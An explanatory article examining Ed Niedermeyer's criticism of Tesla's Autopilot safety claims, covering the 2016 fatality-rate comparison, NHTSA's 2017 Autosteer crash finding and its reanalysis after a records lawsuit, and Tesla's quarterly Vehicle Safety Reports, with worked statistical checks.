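# Ed Niedermeyer's critique of Tesla's Autopilot safety statistics

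## Niedermeyer and Tesla's first Autopilot safety claims in 2016

Ed Niedermeyer is an American journalist who covers the car industry. Since 2016 he has argued that Tesla's published figures don't support the company's claim that its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, makes driving safer. He says Tesla compares new, expensive cars on easy roads with all other vehicles, and withholds the data outsiders would need to check the result. He has made this case against several sets of figures, the first of which was based on a single death.

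### Niedermeyer and Tesla

Niedermeyer has written about cars since 2008, according to his biography at InsideEVs. He began with the collapse and bailout of General Motors and Chrysler, and went on to edit the blog The Truth About Cars. He told the interviewer in Current Affairs' *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla* that he started covering Tesla by accident. The company had announced a station in California's Central Valley that would swap an electric car's drained battery for a full one. He could find nobody who described using it, so he went to look over the Memorial Day weekend of 2015. There were long lines at the regular chargers, but the swap station was closed, although Tesla had told the public and the state's air-quality regulator that it was open. To handle the crowd, Tesla had brought in extra chargers powered by diesel generators. Niedermeyer said he went on to report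 on Tesla for years because the company responded so cynically when he told it what he had seen.

A year later, in June 2016, Niedermeyer, by then editor of the site Daily Kanban, was finishing a story about failing suspensions in the Model S and about agreements that barred owners who accepted goodwill repairs from discussing them. He emailed Tesla his questions on June 8 and later printed the email in Daily Kanban's *Haughty Tesla Brought The PR Disaster Upon Itself* (2016). Tesla answered the story with a blog post titled "A Grain of Salt", which Electric Cars Report (2016) carried. The post named Niedermeyer, accused him of having "fabricated" the issue, and linked him to an old blog series called "Tesla Death Watch". Tesla said it did not know whether he wanted to set "a world record for axe-grinding" or stood to gain financially from the company's misfortunes.

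The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, took at least the second half of his story seriously. It called the nondisclosure agreement "troublesome" in a statement that appears in The Drive's *Tesla Calls Allegations It Tried to Cover Up Model S Suspension Flaw*. Reuters' *Tesla to Clarify How Customers May Disclose Problems* (2016) reports that NHTSA confirmed a day later that Tesla had fixed the wording. This dispute did not concern Autopilot statistics. Tesla published its attack on June 9, three weeks before it disclosed the first Autopilot death, so the attack could not have been a response to what Niedermeyer wrote about that death.

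By 2019 Niedermeyer was a senior editor at the car site The Drive, where he wrote *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* (2019), about the regulator's claim that part of Autopilot had cut crashes by almost 40 percent. His book *Ludicrous: The Unvarnished Story of Tesla Motors* came out the same year. He co-hosts the Autonocast, a podcast about automated vehicles, and in March 2025 he was the guest on *The movement to take down Tesla* (2025), a Decoder episode about the protests against the company. His second Tesla book, *Elon Take the Wheel*, went on sale from BenBella Books on December 1, 2026, and two days later he discussed it on Tech Won’t Save Us' *Elon Musk’s Autopilot Put Profit Before Safety* (2026). The publisher's biography also lists him as program director of the Ride AI Summit, an industry conference on driving automation, and as a consulting producer of the documentary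 *Musk*.

Niedermeyer is not neutral. He called Tesla's self-driving program a fraud in the Current Affairs interview, and the hosts of Left Anchor's *Elon Take the Wheel* summarized the new book's thesis as the claim that Musk's approach was dishonest and dangerous from the start. But his statistical objections are mostly arithmetic that anyone can check.

### A few terms

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while a human supervises. Autosteer is its lane-keeping component. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a download for Model S cars built after September 2014, according to Quartz's *A Tesla was involved in a fatal crash while in autopilot mode*. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a more capable system for city streets as well as highways. Despite the name, Tesla tells drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all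 times, as Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) reported.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure mileage, the miles driven during which a crash could have counted. Tesla prefers to report the inverse, miles per crash or miles per death, so that a higher number is better. A confounder is another difference between two groups that itself changes the crash rate. For example, if drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where a mile is safer than a mile in town, Autopilot driving will have fewer deaths per mile than average even if the system contributes nothing. A careless reader will then credit the software for a difference caused by the type of road.

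### One death in 130 million miles

Joshua Brown, the 40-year-old owner of a technology company in Canton, Ohio, died on May 7, 2016, in Williston, Florida. His Model S was on Autopilot on a divided highway when a tractor-trailer crossed in front of it. The trailer's white side was set against a bright sky, and neither Brown nor the system braked before the car went under it. A month earlier, Brown had credited Autopilot with preventing a collision.

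Tesla informed NHTSA of the fatal crash on May 16 and the public on June 30, after NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation. In its post "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, Tesla described the death as the first known in "just over 130 million miles" of Autopilot driving. It compared this with one death every 94 million miles among all vehicles in the US and one about every 60 million miles worldwide. Tesla also called the data "unequivocal" and claimed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving when a driver oversees the system.

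Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further in July in an email to *Fortune*, which Green Car Reports quoted. He wrote that about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year would have lived "if the Tesla Autopilot was universally available". He told the magazine to do "the bloody math". He probably calculated that going from one death per 60 million miles to one per 130 million would remove 54 percent of deaths.

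Niedermeyer replied that same month in The Daily Beast that Musk's claim came from "insufficient data and flawed comparisons". He spent most of the article on the comparisons and did not calculate how insufficient the data were, although that calculation is short and is a stronger argument against Musk's claim than any in the article.

Assume that deaths are rare, independent events with a steady underlying rate. If that rate would produce an average of λ deaths in 130 million miles, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). At λ = 5.57, the chance of one death or none is 2.5 percent. At λ = 0.0253, the chance of at least one death is 2.5 percent. All values between these are compatible with the record of one death at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 130 million miles by the two values gives a range from one death in 23 million miles to one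 in about 5 billion. Autopilot might have been anywhere from four times as deadly as average US driving to more than fifty times safer.

Critics offered their own benchmarks in place of Tesla's one death per 94 million miles. They had some reason to, because that figure covers every road death in the country, including pedestrians, cyclists, truckers and motorcyclists. Niedermeyer pointed out that motorcycles are 26 times as likely as passenger vehicles to be in a fatal accident. He also cited Sam Abuelsamid, who counted only people inside vehicles and got one death per 135.8 million miles. Green Car Reports used an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) figure of 28 driver deaths per million vehicle-years (one vehicle on the road for one year) among cars and light trucks of model year 2011. At 12,000 miles a year, that comes to one driver death per 428 million miles. For each benchmark,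 the table shows how well Tesla's single death fits the assumption that Autopilot driving had exactly that death rate.

| Benchmark | Miles per death | Deaths expected in 130 million miles | Chance of one or none | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths, worldwide | 60 million | 2.17 | 36% | 89% |
| All road deaths, US | 94 million | 1.38 | 60% | 75% |
| Vehicle occupants, US | 135.8 million | 0.96 | 75% | 62% |
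| Drivers of 2011 models, US | 428 million | 0.30 | 96% | 26% |

Tesla's record did not show that Autopilot was safer than average US driving. If Autopilot had been exactly as deadly as average US driving, it would have produced a record this good or better three times in five. Even if it had been twice as deadly, it would have done so about a quarter of the time. So there was no public basis for Tesla's phrase "statistically significant" or for Musk's claim about saving half a million lives.

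Niedermeyer also read too much into the data. After complaining that there was too little of it, he wrote that Abuelsamid's number made the average US fleet "slightly safer" than Autopilot. The gap between 130 and 135.8 million miles is about 4 percent, too small to establish from a record consistent with anything from 23 million to 5 billion miles. Leaving out pedestrians and motorcyclists removes Tesla's apparent lead but doesn't show that the US fleet was safer. Green Car Reports drew the same kind of conclusion from its figure of 428 million miles, writing that by this measure Autopilot was over three times as dangerous as a typical passenger vehicle, but added that so small a sample made the number almost meaningless.

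Tesla's ratio was fragile because it was based on a single death. Green Car Reports also counted a fatal Autopilot crash in China in January 2016, which had not come to light when Tesla wrote its post. Including that crash lowers the figure from 130 million miles per death to 65 million, well below the 94 million Tesla cited for all US vehicles.

*How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot*, a September 2016 blog post, did the statistical calculation that Niedermeyer had not. Using a standard reliability calculator, it found with 95 percent confidence that Autopilot's rate was no worse than one death per 27.4 million miles. (This bound is one-sided, which is why it differs slightly from 23 million.) To show with the same confidence that Autopilot at least matched one death per 94 million miles, Tesla would have needed 282 million miles with no deaths, or 446 million with one. The post also pointed out that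 a major software change may reset the count of relevant miles to zero, a problem that more driving does not solve. Tesla had just announced a change to radar as a primary sensor.

On the day of Tesla's announcement, even CleanTechnica, an electric-car site whose editor is a friend of the company, passed on a commenter's warning that one death was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement" (*1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)*, 2016).

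### Unlike cars on unlike roads

Niedermeyer's article is strongest in its criticism of the comparison itself, which would have remained flawed even after more miles had made up for the shortage of data.

Niedermeyer's first objection was that Tesla's comparison involved different kinds of roads. Tesla intended Autopilot for divided freeways, without cross-traffic, cyclists or pedestrians, while the national figure covers every kind of street. He cited Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton engineering professor, who had said that such a comparison "has no meaning". Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina called comparisons with population-wide statistics "ludicrous on their face" in a passage that appears in Stanford CIS's *Tesla’s Dubious Claims About Autopilot’s Safety Record*. The reporter who interviewed Smith asked Tesla why it compared such different kinds of driving, and Tesla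 did not respond.

Niedermeyer's objection is right about the direction of the bias but doesn't establish its size, because he gave no figure for how much safer a freeway mile is. Some Autopilot miles were also driven off freeways, though only Tesla knew how many. Brown died on a divided highway where a truck could cross, and Niedermeyer himself has since complained that Tesla let people use the system on any road.

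Niedermeyer did have numbers for the age of the cars. Teslas on the road in 2016 were about 2 years old on average, against 11.5 years for the US fleet. IIHS data gave 79 deaths per million registered vehicle-years for 2004 models when they were new, and 28 for 2011 models. The drop from the 2004 rate to the 2011 rate multiplies the distance driven between deaths by 2.8. Tesla's claimed advantage, 130 million miles between deaths against 94 million, is a factor of only 1.38, so a modest part of the age effect would be enough to produce it with Autopilot switched off.

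There are reasons to be cautious about the 2.8 figure. Niedermeyer called these figures fatalities, but the IIHS rate for 2011 models counts only driver deaths. The two model years were also new at different times, so some of the fall may come from changes in roads, drivers and traffic. And people tend to drive newer cars more, so the average mile is driven in a car younger than the fleet's average age. All of this shrinks the effect, but it would have to shrink a great deal before Tesla's 1.38 meant anything.

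His argument about price is less well supported. A Model S started at $66,000 and a Model X at around $83,000, when the average new vehicle cost less than $35,000. He argued that cars in that price range are among the safest on the road, and that many have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which work whether or not a system like Autopilot is on. He would have compared Teslas with an Audi A7 or a Porsche Cayenne. This is plausible, and Smith made a similar point about large, expensive cars in a crash. But Niedermeyer offered no death rates by price, and the direct evidence on the Model S was too uncertain to be useful. Green Car Reports found a blogger's estimate of 36 driver deaths per million vehicle-years, with a likely range of roughly 0 to 75.

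Price also affects who drives a Tesla, a confounder that others explained more fully than Niedermeyer did. Green Car Reports described the typical Autopilot driver as a wealthy middle-aged man, with few teenagers or drunk drivers in the group. The statistician Mark Palko added, in Good Authority's *Are you safer in a Tesla on autopilot as Elon Musk says*, that drivers choose when to engage the system, and that Tesla itself warned them against using it on sharp curves or in heavy rain, snow or fog. Those harder miles then count as manual driving.

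### Airbags and last-second takeovers

Before any reports of Autopilot crashes, Musk called the system twice as safe as a human driver because cars with Autopilot went twice as far on average before an airbag deployed. Niedermeyer objected that an airbag deployment is not an injury or a death, and that people also die in crashes where no airbag deploys. Frontal crashes of this kind kill about 3,400 Americans a year, roughly a tenth of all road deaths.

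He then dismissed Musk's sample of 47 million miles as "less than 0.00001 percent" of the 3 trillion that Americans drove in 2014. The correct share is about 0.0016 percent, over 150 times larger. He seems to have worked out the fraction and forgotten to convert it to a percentage. The error matters little, because a sample's usefulness depends on how many events it contains rather than its share of national mileage. Airbags deploy far more often than people die, so counting deployments is a reasonable way around the small number of deaths, though it measures a different harm. The comparison is still confounded by differences in road, age and driver.

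Niedermeyer's other objection was that Tesla's count might leave out some crashes. Touching the brake or turning the wheel switches Autopilot off. He quoted an owner who had told *The Wall Street Journal* that Tesla blamed her for a crash because she had braked and so was driving the car herself. If Tesla classified crashes that way, he reasoned, it could exclude a crash from the Autopilot count because the driver reacted a moment before impact. He wrote only that this "may" be limiting the numbers, and one owner's story supports no more than that. He identified no death that Tesla had left out, but since Tesla had counted only one, adding another would have doubled the rate.

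### What can be said for Tesla

Tesla had reasons to publish its figure of 130 million miles. News of a crash doesn't show how many miles Autopilot has driven, and that total is relevant to anyone who wonders whether Autopilot routinely kills people. On the calculation above, the record made it unlikely that supervised Autopilot was more than about four times as deadly as ordinary US driving. Palko, a critic, called the mileage "a very good sign". Fortune (2016) judged the sample too small to establish that the system made cars safer, but saw in it "an early indicator" that it did. That is about as far as a generous reading can go, and it goes too far once road type and vehicle age are taken into account.

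In a statement that Fortune (2016) printed in full on July 6, Tesla also cited "a wealth of internal data" and wrote that it had "robustly validated" Autopilot as better than human. It called a collision a "statistical inevitability" and said that one did not change the system's net benefit to society. These claims may have been true, but Tesla did not release the data, so readers had only the company's word and a ratio that couldn't support them.

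This reflects a moral argument that Tesla has kept making. Musk said in 2022 that people injured by such a system know it and complain, while those whose lives it saves never find out. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* called it "morally indefensible" to withhold such systems from more drivers, given data that it described as incontrovertible. The asymmetry is real, and a regulator who looks only at crashes will miss lives saved. But whether delaying Autopilot or deploying it would kill more people depends on whether it prevents more deaths than it causes, and one death in 130 million miles was too little data to establish that.

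Green Car Reports said the only valid comparison might be between Teslas with Autopilot on and Teslas with it off, on the same kind of road in the same weather, over a few billion miles. Only Tesla had records of when its cars were driving on Autopilot. NHTSA, which was evaluating the Brown crash, could ask for them.

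## The 2017 finding that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

While investigating the Brown crash, NHTSA obtained mileage and airbag records from Tesla for 43,781 cars, covering every Model S from model years 2014 to 2016 and every 2016 Model X with the Autopilot package. It closed the investigation on January 19, 2017, without identifying a defect. In the closing report, NHTSA (2017) wrote that the cars' "crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". This gave Tesla a government safety figure that compared Teslas with Teslas, which seemed to answer the complaint that the company compared its cars with all other vehicles on the road.

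### How NHTSA got its number

NHTSA calculated the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after the cars received Autosteer. Its report showed the two rates on a chart but left out the counts, which became public only through a lawsuit. There were 86 deployments over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 over 235.9 million miles after, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39 percent. Chance is not a plausible explanation with this many crashes, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 percent to one of about 52 percent. The figure was therefore much less vulnerable to chance than Tesla's ratio, which was based on a single death.

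NHTSA counted every mile a car drove once it had Autosteer as "after", whether or not the driver had switched it on, and disclosed this in a footnote. Alain Kornhauser, the Princeton professor whom Niedermeyer had cited in 2016, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *An agency hid Tesla crash data for nearly two years* (2019) that the safety question is whether Autopilot is engaged, rather than whether it is available. He has a point, but NHTSA's method at least avoids comparing Autosteer miles on highways with manual miles on other roads.

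A 40 percent fall in crashes is hard to credit to Autosteer because drivers seem to have used it for only a small share of their miles. By early 2019 Teslas had driven more than 10 billion miles, including somewhat more than 1 billion on Autopilot, according to Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*. The share was probably higher in the cars NHTSA studied, because the fleet total includes cars without the system. If it was a fifth, and those miles were as risky as any others, then preventing every crash while Autosteer was on would have cut the overall crash rate by 20 percent. Either drivers used Autosteer far more than that, or something else produced much of the fall.

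Fortune (2017) reported that Musk tweeted NHTSA's sentence the same day. In March 2018 Walter Huang died in California when his Model X, on Autopilot, drove into a concrete highway barrier. Tesla responded in a post that the US government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%". NHTSA had reported a drop of "almost 40 percent" after Autosteer was installed. Tesla changed the figure to "as much as 40%" and attributed the drop to Autopilot.

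NHTSA contradicted this reading on May 2, 2018, in a statement that Insurance Journal (2018) carried. It called its analysis a "cursory comparison" and said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" or check whether Autosteer was engaged. It had wanted to know whether the cars crashed more often with Autosteer installed, because a higher rate might have called for further investigation. That was a sensible thing for a defects investigator to check, but the 2017 report did not describe the result as a rough screening test. NHTSA did not describe it that way for more than fifteen months, while Tesla advertised the figure.

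### Emergency braking

Niedermeyer first objected to the finding in Daily Kanban in March 2017, before anyone outside NHTSA and Tesla had seen the data. He later explained that he was skeptical because NHTSA did not seem to have controlled for automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning. He said IIHS had found that these features reduced frontal collisions by 40 percent.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) pointed out that Tesla switched on both features before it released Autosteer. The cars therefore had them for all of the "after" miles but not all of the "before" miles, so the braking feature could account for part of a fall in crashes between the two periods.

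But emergency braking can't explain a fall of 40 percent. The match with the IIHS figure is misleading because that figure applies only to rear-end crashes, a phrase NHTSA emphasized in the report Niedermeyer was criticizing. Airbags also deploy when another car hits a Tesla from the side or when a driver leaves the road, so emergency braking would reduce total airbag deployments by less. Some of the miles counted as "before" Autosteer were also driven with emergency braking, which shrinks the difference further. Niedermeyer gave a reason to doubt that Autosteer deserved all the credit, but he didn't show how much belonged elsewhere. Later IIHS insurance data on Nissans support that doubt, showing a benefit from warning and braking but none from added lane centering.

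NHTSA could have tested this by looking at the same models sold without the Autopilot package, but it asked Tesla only about cars with it. If crashes in the cars without the package fell by a similar amount over the same months, Autosteer was not the cause. The firm QCS called those cars "a very natural control group".

### The lawsuit

Randy Whitfield, who runs QCS, a small statistics firm in Maryland, thought the 40 percent figure was too good to accept without evidence. On February 24, 2017, he filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the data and formulas behind it. NHTSA wrote back that it expected to respond by April 14, but sent nothing further. Whitfield sued its parent agency, the Department of Transportation, on June 28. Three weeks later, NHTSA denied the request, saying that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position and expose the agency's internal deliberations.

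A Tesla engineering director supported the first argument with a long declaration about the proprietary secrets that the data could reveal. Neither argument convinced Judge Dabney Friedrich, according to *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy whose president often works with Whitfield. On the claim of secret deliberations, the judge wrote that NHTSA's Jeffrey Quandt appeared to have "simply divided" airbag deployments by miles. Her ruling of September 30, 2018, granted neither side's motion for judgment and told both to prepare for further proceedings. NHTSA gave up before any took place, withdrawing the confidentiality it had granted Tesla and releasing the spreadsheet on November 27, 641 days after the request.

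Whitfield has done consulting work for plaintiffs' lawyers. He said in Salon's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (2019) that no client paid for the suit, and he declares in his report that he has no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. He also put the whole dataset online, so readers don't have to rely on his good faith.

The public's access to Tesla data remained in dispute after the release. In April 2026, a federal judge in Washington let NHTSA withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives from The Washington Post as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

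### The missing miles

To divide a car's miles into "before" and "after" Autosteer, NHTSA asked Tesla for the car's odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. Unless the two are equal, the installation mileage is known only to lie somewhere between them. For many cars, one or both readings were missing. NHTSA left the miles it couldn't classify out of its calculation but kept the crashes that occurred in them.

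QCS sorted the cars by the readings that Tesla had supplied:

| Readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before | Deployments after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and equal | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| Both, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |

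The remaining 135 cars had odder gaps in their records and barely affect the result.

Only the 5,714 cars with equal readings have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose 59 percent after Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

NHTSA assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither reading had Autosteer from the day of sale, and so counted all their miles as "after". That may be right for most of them, but it can't be right for all, because three had an airbag deployment listed before Autosteer. Removing those three deployments would change the overall fall only slightly, from 39 percent to 36.

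The 8,881 cars with a gap are a bigger problem. They drove roughly 59 million uncounted miles between their two readings, 2.6 times their counted "before" miles. In NHTSA's data, their rate appears to fall by more than half, from 1.59 deployments per million miles before Autosteer to 0.71 after. But if most of the gap belongs to "before", NHTSA divided their 36 early deployments by less than half of the miles they drove in that period.

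For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted only the miles after that reading, but it still counted 15 deployments in these cars as "before". The cars contributed 17 percent of all the "before" crashes and none of the "before" miles, so they could only raise the "before" rate.

Nobody outside Tesla knows where in the 59-million-mile gap Autosteer was installed. The following calculation, which QCS did not publish, uses only the totals in the QCS report to work out how much the answer matters.

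| Treatment of the 59-million-mile gap | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as NHTSA did | 1.33 | 0.81 | 39% fall |
| Split evenly | 0.91 | 0.72 | 21% fall |
| All counted as "before" | 0.69 | 0.81 | 17% rise |
| All counted as "after" | 1.33 | 0.65 | 51% fall |

In the even split, for instance, each period gains 29.5 million miles. The 86 early deployments are then spread over 94.3 million miles and the 192 later ones over 265.4 million. The "before" rate drops much further because NHTSA had counted far fewer miles in that period.

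The bottom row of the table supports NHTSA, since the missing miles could in principle have hidden an even larger fall. QCS argued that this was unlikely because most of the gap belonged to cars with very few counted "before" miles, which suggests that NHTSA had missed much of their early driving. The table also adds miles only for the 8,881 cars with a gap, and none for the 14,260 cars that had crashes and no mileage. If the gap is split evenly between "before" and "after" miles, adding about 1,700 "before" miles for each of those 14,260 cars would eliminate the rest of the fall.

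Another way to check the figure is to drop every group that has no "before" miles. That leaves the cars with equal readings and the cars with a gap. Together they had 68 deployments over 64.7 million miles before Autosteer and 109 over 116.1 million after. Their crash rate fell by 11 percent, even with the miles in the gap left out.

NHTSA had said that about one-third of the cars were driven before Autosteer was installed. QCS found that 28,904 of them were, or about two-thirds. The agency had evidently counted only the cars with usable mileage data from before installation and assumed the others had no such miles.

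### Niedermeyer's account of the reanalysis

Niedermeyer was the first to write about the QCS report, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. His article in The Drive came out on February 11, 2019, three days after the report. He called the 40 percent claim "definitively debunked" but wrote later in the article that the data behind the 59 percent rise "hardly make it definitive".

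Both statements are justified. Whitfield only had to show that NHTSA had left out enough miles to change the answer in order to debunk its claim. He would have needed data he trusted to show that Autosteer caused crashes, and he told the Los Angeles Times that he did not vouch for the data and had drawn no such conclusion. Hackaday (2019) summarized the result reasonably well when it said that crashes may have risen by as much as 60 percent, "or maybe not at all".

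The increase is hard to trust for several reasons. It comes from 13 percent of the cars, which are not a random sample, and nobody has explained why Tesla had exact readings for those cars and not the others. It also depends on only 96 deployments. The 95 percent range for the increase runs from about 4 percent to about 140 percent, so the data only just rule out no change.

QCS also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an event from several factors at once. After allowing for mileage, it found that Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag deployment by 2.4, with a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 3.8. Niedermeyer repeated the 2.4 but left out QCS's warning that, in the same model, driving more miles unexpectedly made a deployment less likely. QCS suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that crashed cars might have covered fewer miles because they were in the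 repair shop.

Whatever its cause, this oddity inflated the odds ratio of 2.4. Deployments in these cars doubled from 32 to 64, so the odds roughly doubled too. The cars drove about a quarter more miles after Autosteer, and adjusting for that should have lowered the ratio toward 1.59, the ratio of the plain crash rates, but the model raised it to 2.4. The 59 percent increase in the crash rate is therefore the better summary of these cars, and the 2.4 should be given little weight.

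The data also omit some early crashes. If a crash destroyed a Model S before Tesla released Autosteer, the car never received the software and never entered the "before" count. A crash that destroyed a car afterward did count. This may be why 83 of the 86 cars with a "before" airbag deployment were back on the road later. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, about 19 such missing wrecks would erase the rise in the crash rate. In the full dataset, the same omission would make the true fall larger than the one NHTSA reported. QCS raised the problem itself, and Niedermeyer summarized it briefly.

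He was less careful with other details. He wrote that NHTSA had included "no exposure miles at all" for the 14,260 cars with only a later reading. In fact, NHTSA had counted 78.4 million "after" miles for them, a third of its "after" total, and left out only their "before" miles. Omitting these cars' miles from both periods would have inflated both rates, whereas NHTSA's treatment mainly inflated the "before" rate. Niedermeyer also wrote that the three misplaced deployments among the 14,791 cars were "fundamentally skewing the data", but the problem was minor, as QCS had said.

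The article's weakest part is its suggestion about motive. Niedermeyer wrote that, unless NHTSA explained its secrecy, the public would never know whether the agency was incompetent or whether it or some of its staff had "colluded with Tesla to present misleading data". He left the question open but offered no evidence of collusion beyond the bad analysis and the fight to keep the data secret.

Neither the secrecy nor the error is good evidence of a conspiracy. NHTSA also resists disclosure in cases that have nothing to do with Tesla. Salon counted twelve records lawsuits against the agency since 2007, and all nine that had ended did so with a ruling or settlement that made it produce records. The error is easy to make, since a spreadsheet that treats blank cells as zero will produce it. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had called Tesla's 2016 comparisons ludicrous, told Insurance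 Journal that this was "not scandalous". He saw an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" had taken on more significance than anyone intended. That explanation fits NHTSA's own word, "cursory", but it doesn't excuse the agency for fighting in court for more than a year to keep the calculation secret.

### Replies from Tesla and NHTSA

Tesla replied that QCS had "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles". Whitfield answered in Jalopnik, "We dismissed nothing." Tesla's complaint fairly describes the 59 percent figure, but it is wrong about QCS's criticism of NHTSA, because that criticism accounts for all 43,781 cars and shows what the agency did with each group. Tesla's statement did not mention the missing installation mileages, which only Tesla might have been able to supply.

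Tesla also said that the QCS analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019, and pointed to its own newer crash figures. Old data are a poor guide to later software, but this objection also applies to NHTSA's figure, which came from the same data. Those data ended in July 2016, and Tesla announced substantial changes to the Autopilot hardware that October. Tesla quoted the 40 percent figure again in the same statement that called the data out of date. It also noted that NHTSA had not identified a defect, but omitted the agency's caveat that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

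Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, defended the original finding. He said that most of the data appeared to support NHTSA, that he could not follow QCS's reasons for excluding so many cars, and that he trusted the agency more than what looked to him like a one-man firm. Most of the data do appear to support NHTSA if one accepts its mileage totals, but QCS disputed those totals. Anyone can check the zeros in the "before" column without trusting either party.

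NHTSA did not defend the 40 percent figure. It said in February 2019 that it was reviewing the QCS report "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate". The closing report on its website still contains the "almost 40 percent" sentence, with no correction. The agency later investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. That much larger investigation covered about 2 million cars, and NHTSA listed 467 crashes and 14 deaths in its summary.

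## Tesla's quarterly Vehicle Safety Reports, 2018 to 2025

When Tesla dismissed the QCS analysis in February 2019, it pointed to newer crash figures from its Vehicle Safety Report, a quarterly statement of miles per crash that it had started publishing the previous October. Tesla relied on these reports for the next seven years, and so did researchers, who had almost no other data. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, but not the miles driven with those systems, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

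### What Tesla counted

Each report's statistics took up only a few sentences. The 2018 figures below are from Tesla's *Q3 2018 Vehicle Safety Report* (2018), and the 2025 figures are those quoted in Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

| Miles per crash | Q3 2018 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas on Autopilot | 3.34 million | 6.36 million | up 90% |
| Teslas not on Autopilot | 1.92 million | 993,000 | down 48% |
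| All US vehicles | 492,000 | 702,000 | up 43% |

In Tesla's reports, cars using Autopilot drove 1.7 times as many miles per crash as other Teslas in 2018, and 6.4 times as many in 2025. About half of that increase came from fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot. The rest came from manual driving, which had almost twice as many crashes per mile in 2025 as in 2018.

Tesla's figure for manual driving is hard to trust. Nedelea (2025) reports in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that it was 955,000 miles per crash in the first quarter of 2024 and 1.51 million in the first quarter of 2025. Two quarters later it had fallen to 993,000. A million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year would have roughly 2,000 such crashes a quarter, so chance should move the rate by only a few percent. Seasonal effects can't explain a difference between two first quarters. Either the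 driving in this category or Tesla's way of counting changed a great deal.

In the first report, Tesla said its records included near misses, or "crash-like events", which made its count sound stricter than the government's. Its later description of the method, in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, was narrower. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said corresponds to nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. It counted these crashes regardless of fault, and said another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35 percent of Autopilot crashes.

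Tesla also counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had switched off within five seconds before impact. This largely answers the suspicion Niedermeyer raised in 2016, that a driver's last-second takeover could remove a crash from the Autopilot total. Some crashes may still fall outside this rule. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer unintentionally, 43 of them less than five seconds before the crash. NHTSA also found that Tesla didn't learn of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, because a car can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna.

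The US benchmark doesn't match this definition well because it includes police-reported crashes of every severity. According to NHTSA, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021. Dividing 702,000 miles by 0.18 gives one airbag crash per 3.9 million miles, which would reduce Autopilot's advantage over the average US vehicle from about 9 times to about 1.6 times. This adjustment overcorrects by an unknown amount because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only the seat-belt tensioners.

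Tesla argued that the benchmark makes other drivers look safer than they are, because police records miss as many as half of all crashes. But it added that most of the missing crashes are minor collisions, which its own count also leaves out. Tesla now acknowledges on its website that the federal police-report data mainly cover crashes in which restraints may not have deployed.

### Niedermeyer and the quarterly reports

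Niedermeyer seems to have written little about these reports. In his February 2019 article for The Drive, four months after the first report, he complained that Tesla "repeatedly puts out easily-debunked statistics". But he linked those words to his 2016 article in The Daily Beast and didn't mention the new figures.

By January 2022, when Current Affairs interviewed him, Niedermeyer's case against Autopilot no longer depended on crash rates. He argued that people are worse at supervising a system that rarely fails than they are at driving, and that everyone eventually stops paying attention. He blamed Tesla for weak driver monitoring and for allowing Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

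NHTSA later found evidence for the claim about attention. It could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, and in 59 of them an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. This evidence helps explain how Autopilot crashes happen, but it can't show whether they happen more often than crashes in manual driving.

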